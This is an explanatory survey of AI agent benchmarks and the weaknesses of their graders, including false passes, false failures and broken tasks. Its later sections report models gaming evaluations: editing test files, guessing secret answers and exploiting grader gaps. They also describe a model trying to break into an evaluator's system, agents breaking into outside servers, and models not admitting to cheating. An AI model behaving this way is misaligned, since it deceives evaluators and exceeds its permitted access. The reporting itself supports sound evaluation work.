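The test has two settings, an online shop and an airline. Each setting's database contains 500 customers. The shop's also contains 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's contains 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The researchers designed the simplest tables, tools and rules they could, based loosely on real ones, and gpt-4 wrote code that filled the tables with invented data. The agent in the shop has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. It also gets a written policy. Under one of the policy's rules, a customer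 can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

A second language model plays the customer. In one task, it is told to play Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief. Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers the one that saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save.

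The agent can't see these instructions. It has to identify the customer, look up the order and see that the policy allows either the return or the exchange. It then has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and tell Davis both figures. After getting confirmation, it has to call the return tool with the right order, item and credit card. The agent can take up to 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls. The run normally ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal.

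The grader multiplies two values, each of which is 0 or 1:

reward = database correct × information given

The first value is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can otherwise take any course. A reset only requires reloading the original database.

This grading method is strict and uses few resources, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time, and the grader would reject some correct runs. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each task, ran a gpt-4-turbo agent on it, read the conversation and revised the instructions until they found no more ambiguity. They ran every shop task more than 40 times this way and examined those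 with low success rates. They acknowledge that this process may have biased the tasks, because they used one particular agent to refine them.

The policy matters much less in the shop than at the airline. Removing it from the agent's prompt lowered gpt-4o's success rate by 4.4 points in the shop and by 22.4 points at the airline, where baggage allowances depend on membership and cabin class. A good score in the shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows written rules, since it can get most of that score by common sense.

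The customer in τ-bench can only talk, but in technical support the customer also has to restart the phone or change its settings. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose simulated customers have their own tools. The agent and the customer act on a shared state, but each has separate actions and observations. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the customer has 30 for a mock phone, such as tools to read the status bar or switch airplane mode on and off.

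Suppose a customer reports that mobile data isn't working. The set-up code has switched on airplane mode and turned off roaming for the line. The agent can turn roaming back on in the company's system, but it has to ask the customer to check the phone and switch off airplane mode. At the end, the grader checks only whether the connection works, not what the agent and the customer said to each other.

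Because these faults are independent, a program can combine them into tasks. Each fault comes with code that causes it, code that fixes it and code that checks the result. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 combinations from 15 groups of faults and selected 114 for the test. For each combination, the program confirms that the fixes solve the problem and that the problem persists until the last fix is in place. The researchers also gave some customers a persona, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing.

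They then measured how much of the difficulty comes from dealing with a customer. In one version, where the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools itself, gpt-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher. Errors by the simulated customer may account for some of the lost points. Such errors prevented success in 6% of the telephone conversations the researchers reviewed, 12% of those in the shop and 13% of those at the airline.

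### Terminal-Bench: a command line

A command line needs much less rebuilding than a shop or a customer because it already consists of text, and a container can run the same Linux tools that programmers use. Terminal-Bench, which appeared in May 2025, gives every task its own Docker container. According to the Terminal-Bench team's launch post, each task is a folder with a file that builds the container, a task description, a solution that a person has checked, and a set of tests. The test program builds a new container for each attempt.

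The first version had 80 tasks, from configuring networks to playing games. In one physics task, the container holds data from a Raman spectrum, which records how a material scatters laser light, and the agent has to fit curves to two known peaks. The file gives wavelengths in nanometers, but physicists usually state the positions of these peaks in another unit, the wavenumber, so the agent has to notice the mismatch and convert the values. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the agent must then report four numbers for each peak, including its position and height, and the tests check the result.

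In the launch post's example, the agent was Terminus, a deliberately simple scaffold that only lets a model send keystrokes to a terminal window. The model looked for the peaks at their usual positions without converting the units. The fitting program ran without an error but returned nonsense, including negative peak heights. The model wrote that it was checking whether the results made sense, then accepted them.

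Anyone can propose a task for Terminal-Bench. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, contributed one that involves building the Linux kernel from its source code. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for version 3.0. The Terminal-Bench team describes a review that combines automatic checks, a language model as judge, several human reviewers and trial runs, including some in which an agent tries to cheat. Version 3.0 also copies the agent's finished files to a separate container for grading, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

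Version 3.0 also gives agents internet access, on the grounds that they should have their full set of tools. Agents are instructed not to search for solutions to the specific task. Evaluators still control the container and the tests, but what an agent finds online can change from month to month.

### Scores at launch and since

The table compares the designs. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Test | Setting | Tasks | Grader | Human score | Best score at or near launch | Recent best score |
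|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 812 | Answer comparison, partly by an LLM judge; programs that inspect the sites | 78.24% | 14.41% (GPT-4) | – |
| OSWorld | Ubuntu virtual machine | 369 | End-state check with custom scripts | 72.36% | 12.24% (GPT-4) | 90.2% (agent framework), 86.0% (Claude Fable 5), both on OSWorld-Verified |
| τ-bench | Company database and simulated customer | 115 shop, 50 airline | Database comparison and search for required facts | – | 61.2% shop, 35.2% airline (GPT-4o) | – |
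| τ²-bench, telephone company | As above, with a phone the customer controls | 114 | End-state check of the service | – | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Claude Fable 5 in first place (June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench | Docker container with a command line | 80 at launch, 66 in version 4.0 | Tests written for each task | – | 43.2% (Claude Opus 4) | 91.4% on version 2.1 (Claude Fable 5.1), 34.4% on version 3.0 at its release (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

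The human scores are rough estimates, although they are reported to two decimal places. WebArena's 78% comes from five computer science graduate students who attempted 170 of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues traced half of these students' failures to misread requests, partial answers and unfinished work, so many of the failed tasks were possible. *WebATLAS* (2025) nonetheless treats the 78% as the share of tasks that people can do at all. When Xie and colleagues had computer science students try 100 WebArena tasks for comparison, the students completed 88%. Researchers who want a cleaner test often use WebArena-Lite, a checked selection of 165 tasks, whose scores aren't directly comparable with scores on all 812.

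GPT-4's score at WebArena's launch also depended on one sentence in the prompt. When the prompt told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 stopped early on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70%. Without that sentence, it scored 14.41%.

OSWorld scores have risen the most. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%. Some of the rise since 2024 comes from changes to the test. Claude Fable 5 had up to 100 steps, while the launch experiments allowed 15. In July 2025, XLANG Lab announced repairs to faulty tasks on its *OSWorld* site, and "Verified" refers to the repaired version.

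Another difference makes the progress look smaller than it was. GPT-4 scored 12.24% with an accessibility tree that gave it the position of every button, while Claude Fable 5 had no accessibility tree. With screenshots alone, the best model in 2024 reached 5.80%. Claude Fable 5's score is well above the human score of 72.36%, but the people tested were students who had not used the software before. An office worker who used LibreOffice every day would probably have done better.

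τ²-bench has also become easier for the best models, although the size of the change is less clear. In June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 had the best result on the telephone tasks in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

Terminal-Bench scores depend as much on the version as on the model. Merrill and Shaw (2025), two of the benchmark's creators, reported 43.2% for Claude Opus 4 on the first version, days after the launch. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* results listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. By then, version 3.0 had introduced harder tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, and the best score on 3.0 at its release was 34.4%, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

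The Terminal-Bench team changed the test again in version 4.0, so scores can't be compared directly with those on version 3.0. They extended the time limit to eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. They removed two because all the latest models solved them every time, and two others because solutions had become public.

XLANG Lab also started over with OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

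### What the environments cost

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months building OSWorld, or almost five hours per task. Setting up a task's starting state took about one hour, and writing and examining the check took about two. Most of the remaining time went into finding tasks and double-checking them. The work involved helps explain why these tests have hundreds of tasks or fewer, while exams for language models often have thousands.

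Test environments can need repairs after publication. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. The *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page from Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, lists three causes. Some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, some gave agents too little time or computing power for a valid solution, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. The repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 12.1%, although the model had not changed.

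Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that users can tell how an update affects older results. If the first number changes, evaluators have to rerun the agents because the tasks or the agents' resources are different. If only the second number changes, they can regrade the saved files with the new tests. If only the third changes, old scores remain valid. For example, according to Artificial Analysis, version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated graders.

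Running the tests also costs money. In 2024, one conversation in τ-bench's shop cost about 61 cents, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. Longer tasks can use very large amounts of text. In the Terminal-Bench team's runs of version 4.0, Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion.

### Generating environments automatically

Since most of the cost of building environments is human labor, several groups have tried to generate them automatically. τ²-bench automates only part of the work, because people still wrote and refined the building blocks for its fault combinations. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for websites in *WebForge*. They also wanted to fix the sites in WebArena and similar tests, which they see as too clean. Real sites interrupt visitors with pop-ups and cookie notices, and their pages sometimes load slowly.

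WebForge passes each task through four agents:

1. The planning agent receives a subject area and a difficulty level. One language model drafts a task with a high temperature setting, which makes its output more varied, and another corrects the draft. The plan sets the difficulty on seven scales, such as the depth of navigation and the amount of reasoning.
2. The generation agent collects real data and images from the web and builds the site, along with a reference answer and a written solution.
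3. The refinement agent goes through a list of quality rules, repairs faults and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and network delays.
4. The validation agent follows the written solution in a real browser and rejects the task if it doesn't arrive at the reference answer within 50 actions.

The finished site is a set of files that evaluators can open in a browser without running a server. The browser stores data such as the contents of a shopping cart. To grade tasks that require the agent to take actions, the site computes a code from the agent's accumulated actions. The agent reports the code, and a language model compares it with the reference. The site also produces misleading codes for wrong results and encrypts its data, so that an agent can't just read the answer in the files.

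Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed validation. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest overall score at 75.9%, ahead of Claude-4.5-Sonnet at 69.9% and GPT-5.2 at 59.5%. The difficulty levels worked as intended, with the average score of all 14 model configurations falling from 73.9% on the easiest level to 54.8% and 28.1% on the next two.

Yuan and colleagues present WebForge as a way to make tests realistic, repeatable and cheap to expand all at once. The case for repeatability and cheap expansion is strong. Realism is harder to establish, because the disturbances added to the sites come from a list of rules and include only what the rules' writers thought of. The sites also have no server behind them, whereas WebArena's shop runs on real store software.

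WebForge's validation agent is given the solution, so a pass shows only that the written steps lead to the reference answer. A person might still read the instructions differently or find another answer that is equally correct. In OSWorld, people who had not written a task caught many such problems by trying to do it, but WebForge does not include this human check.

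## How does a benchmark decide that a task was done, and how often is it wrong?

A grader can fail an agent that did the task (a false negative), which makes the success rate too low, or pass an agent that didn't (a false positive), which makes it too high. Some benchmarks have many errors of both kinds, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders compare the text of an agent's answer with a reference answer. Exact matching fails any answer that differs from the reference, even if it means the same thing. Substring matching allows extra words by passing any answer that contains the reference. But Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that it can also pass an agent that lists every possible answer or puts "not" before the right one.

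An end-state check inspects the files, database or application after the agent stops. It suits tasks that an agent can do in many ways. It can wrongly fail an agent whose result is acceptable but wasn't foreseen by the check's writer. It can also wrongly pass an agent that causes damage elsewhere if it inspects only the part of the system that should change. Nor can it detect a broken rule that doesn't affect the end state. In τ-bench, an agent that makes the right refund without asking the customer to confirm leaves the same database as one that asks. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the correct end state by breaking the procedure. According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Cao and colleagues found corrupt success in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

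Program tests run the code that the agent wrote or changed, but they cover only the cases their writer thought of. The tasks in KernelBench, for example, are to write fast code for graphics processors, and the tests run each program on random numbers that always have the same shape and memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of these programs, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Tests can also require something the agent was never asked to do. The Terminal-Bench team reports that the instructions for one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 called for a query in PostgreSQL (a common database system), but the tests checked for the output of a different system. Even good tests check less than a project's maintainers do when they decide whether to accept a change.

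An LLM judge can recognize a correct answer even when the wording is unfamiliar, but its errors are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule, and its accuracy varies by subject. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that, before relying on a judge, developers compare it with human graders and check whether it gives the same verdict twice. WebArena's developers had not reported such a check. The benchmark's judge accepts an empty reply as correct on tasks where the right answer is "N/A".

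Step-by-step grading scores an agent's actions or intermediate goals. It can show where the agent failed and give credit for partial progress. A grader that compares each action with one recorded solution, as in AgentBench's web browsing test, penalizes sensible detours. If a judge assesses each step instead, it makes many more decisions per task, and each can be wrong.

### Task validity and outcome validity

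Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions. The table gives an example of each kind of failure, from Zhu and colleagues and from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

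| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | An agent passes τ-bench's impossible requests by doing nothing | OSWorld asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery data |
| Outcome validity fails | A faulty repair passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified | WebArena rejects a correct list of book recommendations |

In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix real bugs reported in open-source projects. People had checked its tests by hand, but Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some wrong repairs still passed, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

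The τ-bench example follows from its scoring formula. Some simulated customers ask the airline for something its policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, and these tasks require no facts in the reply, so both values in the formula are 1 and the agent passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline set, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running on GPT-4o.

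It is debatable which condition this breaks. Zhu and colleagues call it a failure of task validity in one place but list it under their outcome checks in another. If the task is to leave the database alone, the idle agent completed it, and the fault is in the task. But if the agent is supposed to explain to a customer why a change isn't possible, the grader was wrong to pass an agent that did nothing.

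### The checklist and the ten benchmarks

To find such faults systematically, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They began with 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that had won awards at academic conferences. They combined their findings with published reports of faults, existing software for evaluating agents, good practice in software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. Of the checklist's 43 checks, 10 concern task validity (for example, whether every trace of the previous task is gone before the next one starts), 20 concern outcome validity, and 13 concern what developers report about their benchmark.

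They then applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, including τ-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench but not AgentBench. A benchmark got one point for each check it satisfied. Where the checklist pointed to a fault, the researchers ran experiments to measure its effect.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight were published with no mention of weaknesses in their design.

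Most of the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured made agents look better than they were. WebArena overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because its text matching ignored irrelevant additions and its judge was unchecked. In one case it accepted "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53 minutes, when the correct answer was 63. In SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs, because the benchmark didn't fully separate the agent from the tests.

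In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser no longer worked because outside websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 points on the Chrome tasks.

These figures measure different things. The 28 points are an error in an actual agent's score, while the 38% at the airline is what an idle agent would score. A real agent may fail those same tasks because it tries to help and makes a change that the policy forbids. Still, the idle agent shows that a score of 40% on this test can reflect almost no competence.

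Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench while it was in development. This benchmark asks agents to exploit known security flaws in web applications. One of its checks looked for a sign that could appear even when the attack had failed. The repairs reduced how much the benchmark overstated performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result.

### Correct runs that count as failures

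Dong and colleagues looked for the opposite error, in which a benchmark scores a success as a failure. They took 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models from different companies independently labelled each one, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the trajectories, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' labels.

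Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result, and in seven the task was broken. Another five verdicts were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct runs rejected | Broken tasks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (WebArena with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
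| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

Most of these samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, and even the overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. Still, the types of error fit the types of grader. WebArena mostly compares answers, and its errors involved correct answers in the wrong form. The broken tasks in AssistantBench came from the open web, where agents got an error from a search engine and then a CAPTCHA. WorkArena, which checks particular records and fields in a company database, had no detected errors.

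An agent that fails half its tasks would score about five points higher if graders accepted the correct runs they now reject (0.5 × 10.7%). The share of failures caused by benchmark errors probably rises as agents improve, because better agents solve more of the hard tasks but still fail the impossible ones.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews every run marked as a failure when GPT-5.5 attempted the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite in four set-ups. In each set-up, the reviewers found that between 9 and 14 of these runs had satisfied the request, which is 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points of the score. They changed a verdict only if the state of the website, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the task was done, and did not count the agent's own claim to have finished.

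The corrections also changed the comparison between two set-ups that gave GPT-5.5 the same scaffold but different step limits. It originally passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and only 43 with a limit of 25, so the extra steps appeared to make it worse. After the review the totals were 58 and 57, which means that grading errors caused nearly all of the apparent loss.

Neither group reviewed runs that the graders had passed, so their corrections could only raise scores. This is why Gan and colleagues find WebArena's grader too strict while Zhu and colleagues find it too lenient. Both are right, but without also reviewing the runs that passed, nobody can tell from these numbers whether a WebArena score is too high or too low overall.

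### Repairs to WebArena and τ-bench

ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* is the most thorough repair of WebArena. Reviewers went through all 812 tasks with their reference answers and graders, corrected faults and rewrote ambiguous instructions. They removed the LLM judge and the substring matching. The agent now has to return its answer in a fixed structure with an explicit status code, and the grader compares values by type, so it can treat two ways of writing the same date or price as equal. For tasks that change a site, the grader checks the data behind the page. Evaluators can also score a run from a recording of its network traffic, without running the websites again.

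On the one baseline agent tested, these changes reduced false negatives by about 11%. The summary of *WebArena Verified* attributes the original problems to "normal benchmark maturation rather than flaws in the paradigm". This is a fair reply to critics who would abandon such tests, since the websites did not have to change. However, an agent that does the task can now fail because it returns a badly formed answer, so the score again depends partly on following a format, as it did in AgentBench's database tasks.

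A repaired grader helps only if researchers use it. Gan and colleagues still used the original WebArena grader for their tests in 2026, and all older published scores come from it.

τ-bench needed different repairs, because many of its faults were in the tasks and answer keys. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks had instructions that lacked necessary detail. For example, a simulated customer might ask to pay "with the credit card" when the account has several. Yao and colleagues had used repeated trial runs to remove exactly this kind of ambiguity, but trials with one agent evidently don't catch all of it.

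Because of these and other errors, no agent could score much more than about 70% on the airline tasks or 92% on the shop tasks. An agent that did nothing would have scored 38% on the original airline test, and one that did everything right would have scored about 70%, which left only about 32 points to distinguish good agents. τ²-bench kept the airline and shop tasks with the same faults.

Some of the answer keys rewarded the wrong behaviour. Researchers at Princeton University who run a leaderboard for agents exclude 24 of the 50 airline tasks from their main results. Their page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the reasons. Some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks. Some tasks also involved dates that had already passed.

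Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. In March 2026, the maintainers of Barres and colleagues' benchmark released τ³-bench, which includes more than 75 task fixes based on the analysis in *SABER*, and they now mark the original τ-bench as outdated. Correcting tasks doesn't by itself remove the idle agent's advantage. When the right response is a refusal, the correct end state is still an unchanged database, so only a check of the conversation could distinguish an agent that explained the refusal from one that wrote nothing.

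### OSWorld under review

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the benchmark's major update in July 2025. One reviewer classified every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. Epoch AI concluded that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, which it describes as a normal rate for AI benchmarks.

Some of the checks were too strict. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the grader requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which isn't in the request. Others were too lenient. In another task, the user wants to "zoom out a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. One answer key contained a miscalculated price. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify.

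Many more tasks were valid but ambiguous. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to a group. One reviewer considered the task hopeless, while the other guessed the intended meaning. An agent that guesses wrong fails for a reason that has little to do with using a computer, although it is still useful to know whether an agent can guess well, because people at work also give vague instructions.

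The reviewers also found that about 15% of the tasks can be done in a terminal alone. For another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts, especially in spreadsheets. On the official leaderboard, systems with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those that could only use the screen. This isn't a fault if the score is meant to show that an agent can complete tasks like filling in a spreadsheet, but the score is weak evidence that it can operate a program that has no such shortcut.

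Comparisons over time are difficult because about 10% of the tasks depend on live internet data and the instructions have changed. The July 2025 update revised most of the instructions, and the developers had altered another 10% by the time of the review. Epoch AI commends the corrections but notes that few benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks are edited this way.

Invalid tasks matter more now that the best systems score between 86% and 90% on OSWorld-Verified. If around 10% of the tasks are still invalid, many of the remaining failures may be due to flaws in the tasks. A further gain of two or three points could then mean that an agent got better at guessing what the grader will accept.

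### Grading the steps: OSWorld-Pro

OSWorld gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails just before the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into subgoals and grades each subgoal. It has 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent must complete in order. A language model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them.

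Annotators then went through recorded runs one step at a time. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

People can't do this for every new model, so Wang and colleagues used the labels to test LLM judges. The best one, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, reads a whole trajectory at once, which can include hundreds of screenshots. In 94.1% of cases, it agreed with the annotators on whether a subgoal was completed, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%). It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, scoring 61.9 on a 100-point measure of agreement, compared with 91.6 for people. The researchers therefore use the human labels to decide which subgoals were possible when they calculate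 the final scores.

On OSWorld-Pro, an agent passes a task only if it completes every possible subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and the open model MiniMax M3 scored 28.9%, compared with 75.2%. The grading method alone doesn't explain these differences. OSWorld-Pro also has longer tasks, more programs and less common versions of Linux.

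Grading by subgoal shows differences that a final score leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the subgoals that were possible, compared with 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, but it finished only 74.8% of whole tasks, fewer than Opus 4.8 did. Its missed subgoals must have been spread over more tasks. The method also shows wasted steps, which matter to an employer who pays for each one. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on actions unrelated to the task. When a subgoal was impossible, Claude Opus 5 gave up after 9.5 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept trying for 39.8.

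GPT-5.6 Sol is both a judge and one of the models being judged. Wang and colleagues are reassured that it ranked four Claude models above itself. This makes strong favouritism unlikely, although it could still have given itself a slightly higher score without changing the ranking.

### What graders permit

The faults described so far are mostly accidents, and they help or hurt an agent by chance if it is only trying to do its task. Another concern is that an agent could seek them out.

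In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, built an agent to exploit the scoring systems of eight well-known benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored at or near 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld. It did not solve any of the tasks. Its OSWorld score was slightly higher than that of the students who tried the tasks for the original study.

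The Berkeley researchers attribute this to a general failure to properly separate the system that runs the agent from the system that scores it, which let the agent read or affect things that should have been out of its reach. Wang says this happens because benchmark developers skip the design stages that were once standard in software projects.

The team designed its agent to get past these graders, so the result shows what the graders would accept but doesn't show that any score on a public leaderboard came about this way. Evaluators have to read the trajectories of ordinary agents to find out what those agents do.

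### What tested models did

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In late 2025 it used an LLM-based tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. Hamin and Edelman, who report the findings, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. They divide it into solution contamination, where the agent gets information that gives away the solution, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

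Successful cheating was rare in most of the benchmarks. Agents found answers online in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, they copied from a later version of the software in 0.1% of runs and passed the tests without really fixing the software in 0.2%. The rate was highest on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at 4.8%, where agents produced the required effect on a server without using the security flaw they were supposed to exploit. Hamin and Edelman give all these figures as lower bounds.

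Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess a secret answer from the wording of the puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the test files in a few tasks. CAISI explains that this didn't work either, because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in newer models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that every model AISI had examined for cheating tried to cheat in some of the cybersecurity tests. One of these tests was impossible by mistake, and the model taking it kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

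When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive, and some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend in its tests, and suggests that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and according to NIST they found that more capable models generally cheated more often, some in most cases. An agent has no honest way to pass an impossible task, so a high rate of cheating there doesn't imply a high rate on tasks it can solve.

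The consequences can also reach beyond the test. Wang and colleagues cite a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which agents broke into another organization's servers to obtain restricted answers.

### When ordinary behaviour produces a false score

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a score required the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, a condition they call protocol validity. They leave aside whether the agent broke a rule. Searching the web or reading a file can be legitimate and still make a score meaningless if the agent finds the solution there.

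The method reports a case only if the record of a run shows that the benchmark made a shortcut available, that the agent's result depended on it (or the grader gave credit for nothing), and that the final score counted that result. Reading a hidden file without using it doesn't count. An LLM judge proposes each finding, and a program checks that the cited evidence exists. On 53 hand-labelled runs, 94% of the cases the method reported were real, and it found 76% of the real cases.

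Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share of positive cases ranged from zero in five of the groups to 67.0% in Frontier Science, where agents often found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. AutoLab, which includes some problems with published optimal solutions, came second with 66.7%. The figure for Terminal-Bench was 7.7% (four of 52 runs), but the researchers had picked those runs because they looked suspicious. They picked the runs from all three versions of SWE-bench in the study for the same reason. None of these percentages estimates how common the problem is in the benchmark as a whole.

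The highest rates are far above CAISI's but do not contradict them, because they were measured differently. The 67.0% is a share of passing runs only, on questions whose answers were on the internet, and it includes behaviour that no rule forbade. CAISI counted successful cheating as a share of all runs, on mostly different tests.

In five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare the inflated score with a score for the same work without the shortcut. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest difference came from WildClawBench, which gave full marks to an empty submission. Better behaviour by the model would not have prevented that error.

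### Responses from developers and evaluators

Developers have mostly responded to such findings with repairs. CVE-Bench's developers released a new version that closes several of the loopholes, and CAISI said it would adopt the changes. Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes repairs to 28 tasks, 11 of which drew on work by Z.AI, a Chinese model developer that had done its own check of the benchmark. After these repairs, every task could be solved by at least one of the tested agents, so none was impossible. According to Buntz, OpenAI instead retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined.

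CAISI recommends that evaluators read trajectories for signs of cheating, with the help of AI tools, and state in the prompt what the agent may and may not do. Clear rules make it possible to tell a forbidden shortcut from a resourceful solution. Shao and colleagues add that evaluators should repeat the audit whenever the tasks, scaffold, grader or agents change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

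AISI reviews the trajectories by hand for every capability result it publishes, and to its knowledge none of those results includes successful cheating. The review takes time and doesn't always make a result reliable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

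## Can an agent score well by remembering the test?

Evaluators reset a closed environment so that every agent faces the same test, but an identical start also lets an agent memorize the test. If a desktop always opens with the same windows in the same places, and the same click always has the same effect, an agent can complete a task without looking at the screen by repeating a sequence of clicks that worked before.

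Researchers ran into this problem in the 2010s when they tested learning programs on an emulator of the Atari 2600, an early games console. Almost all of its games ran identically every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploited this by recording the action sequences it had tried, repeating the best one and occasionally trying a random change. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a well-known learning system, averaged 3,501.

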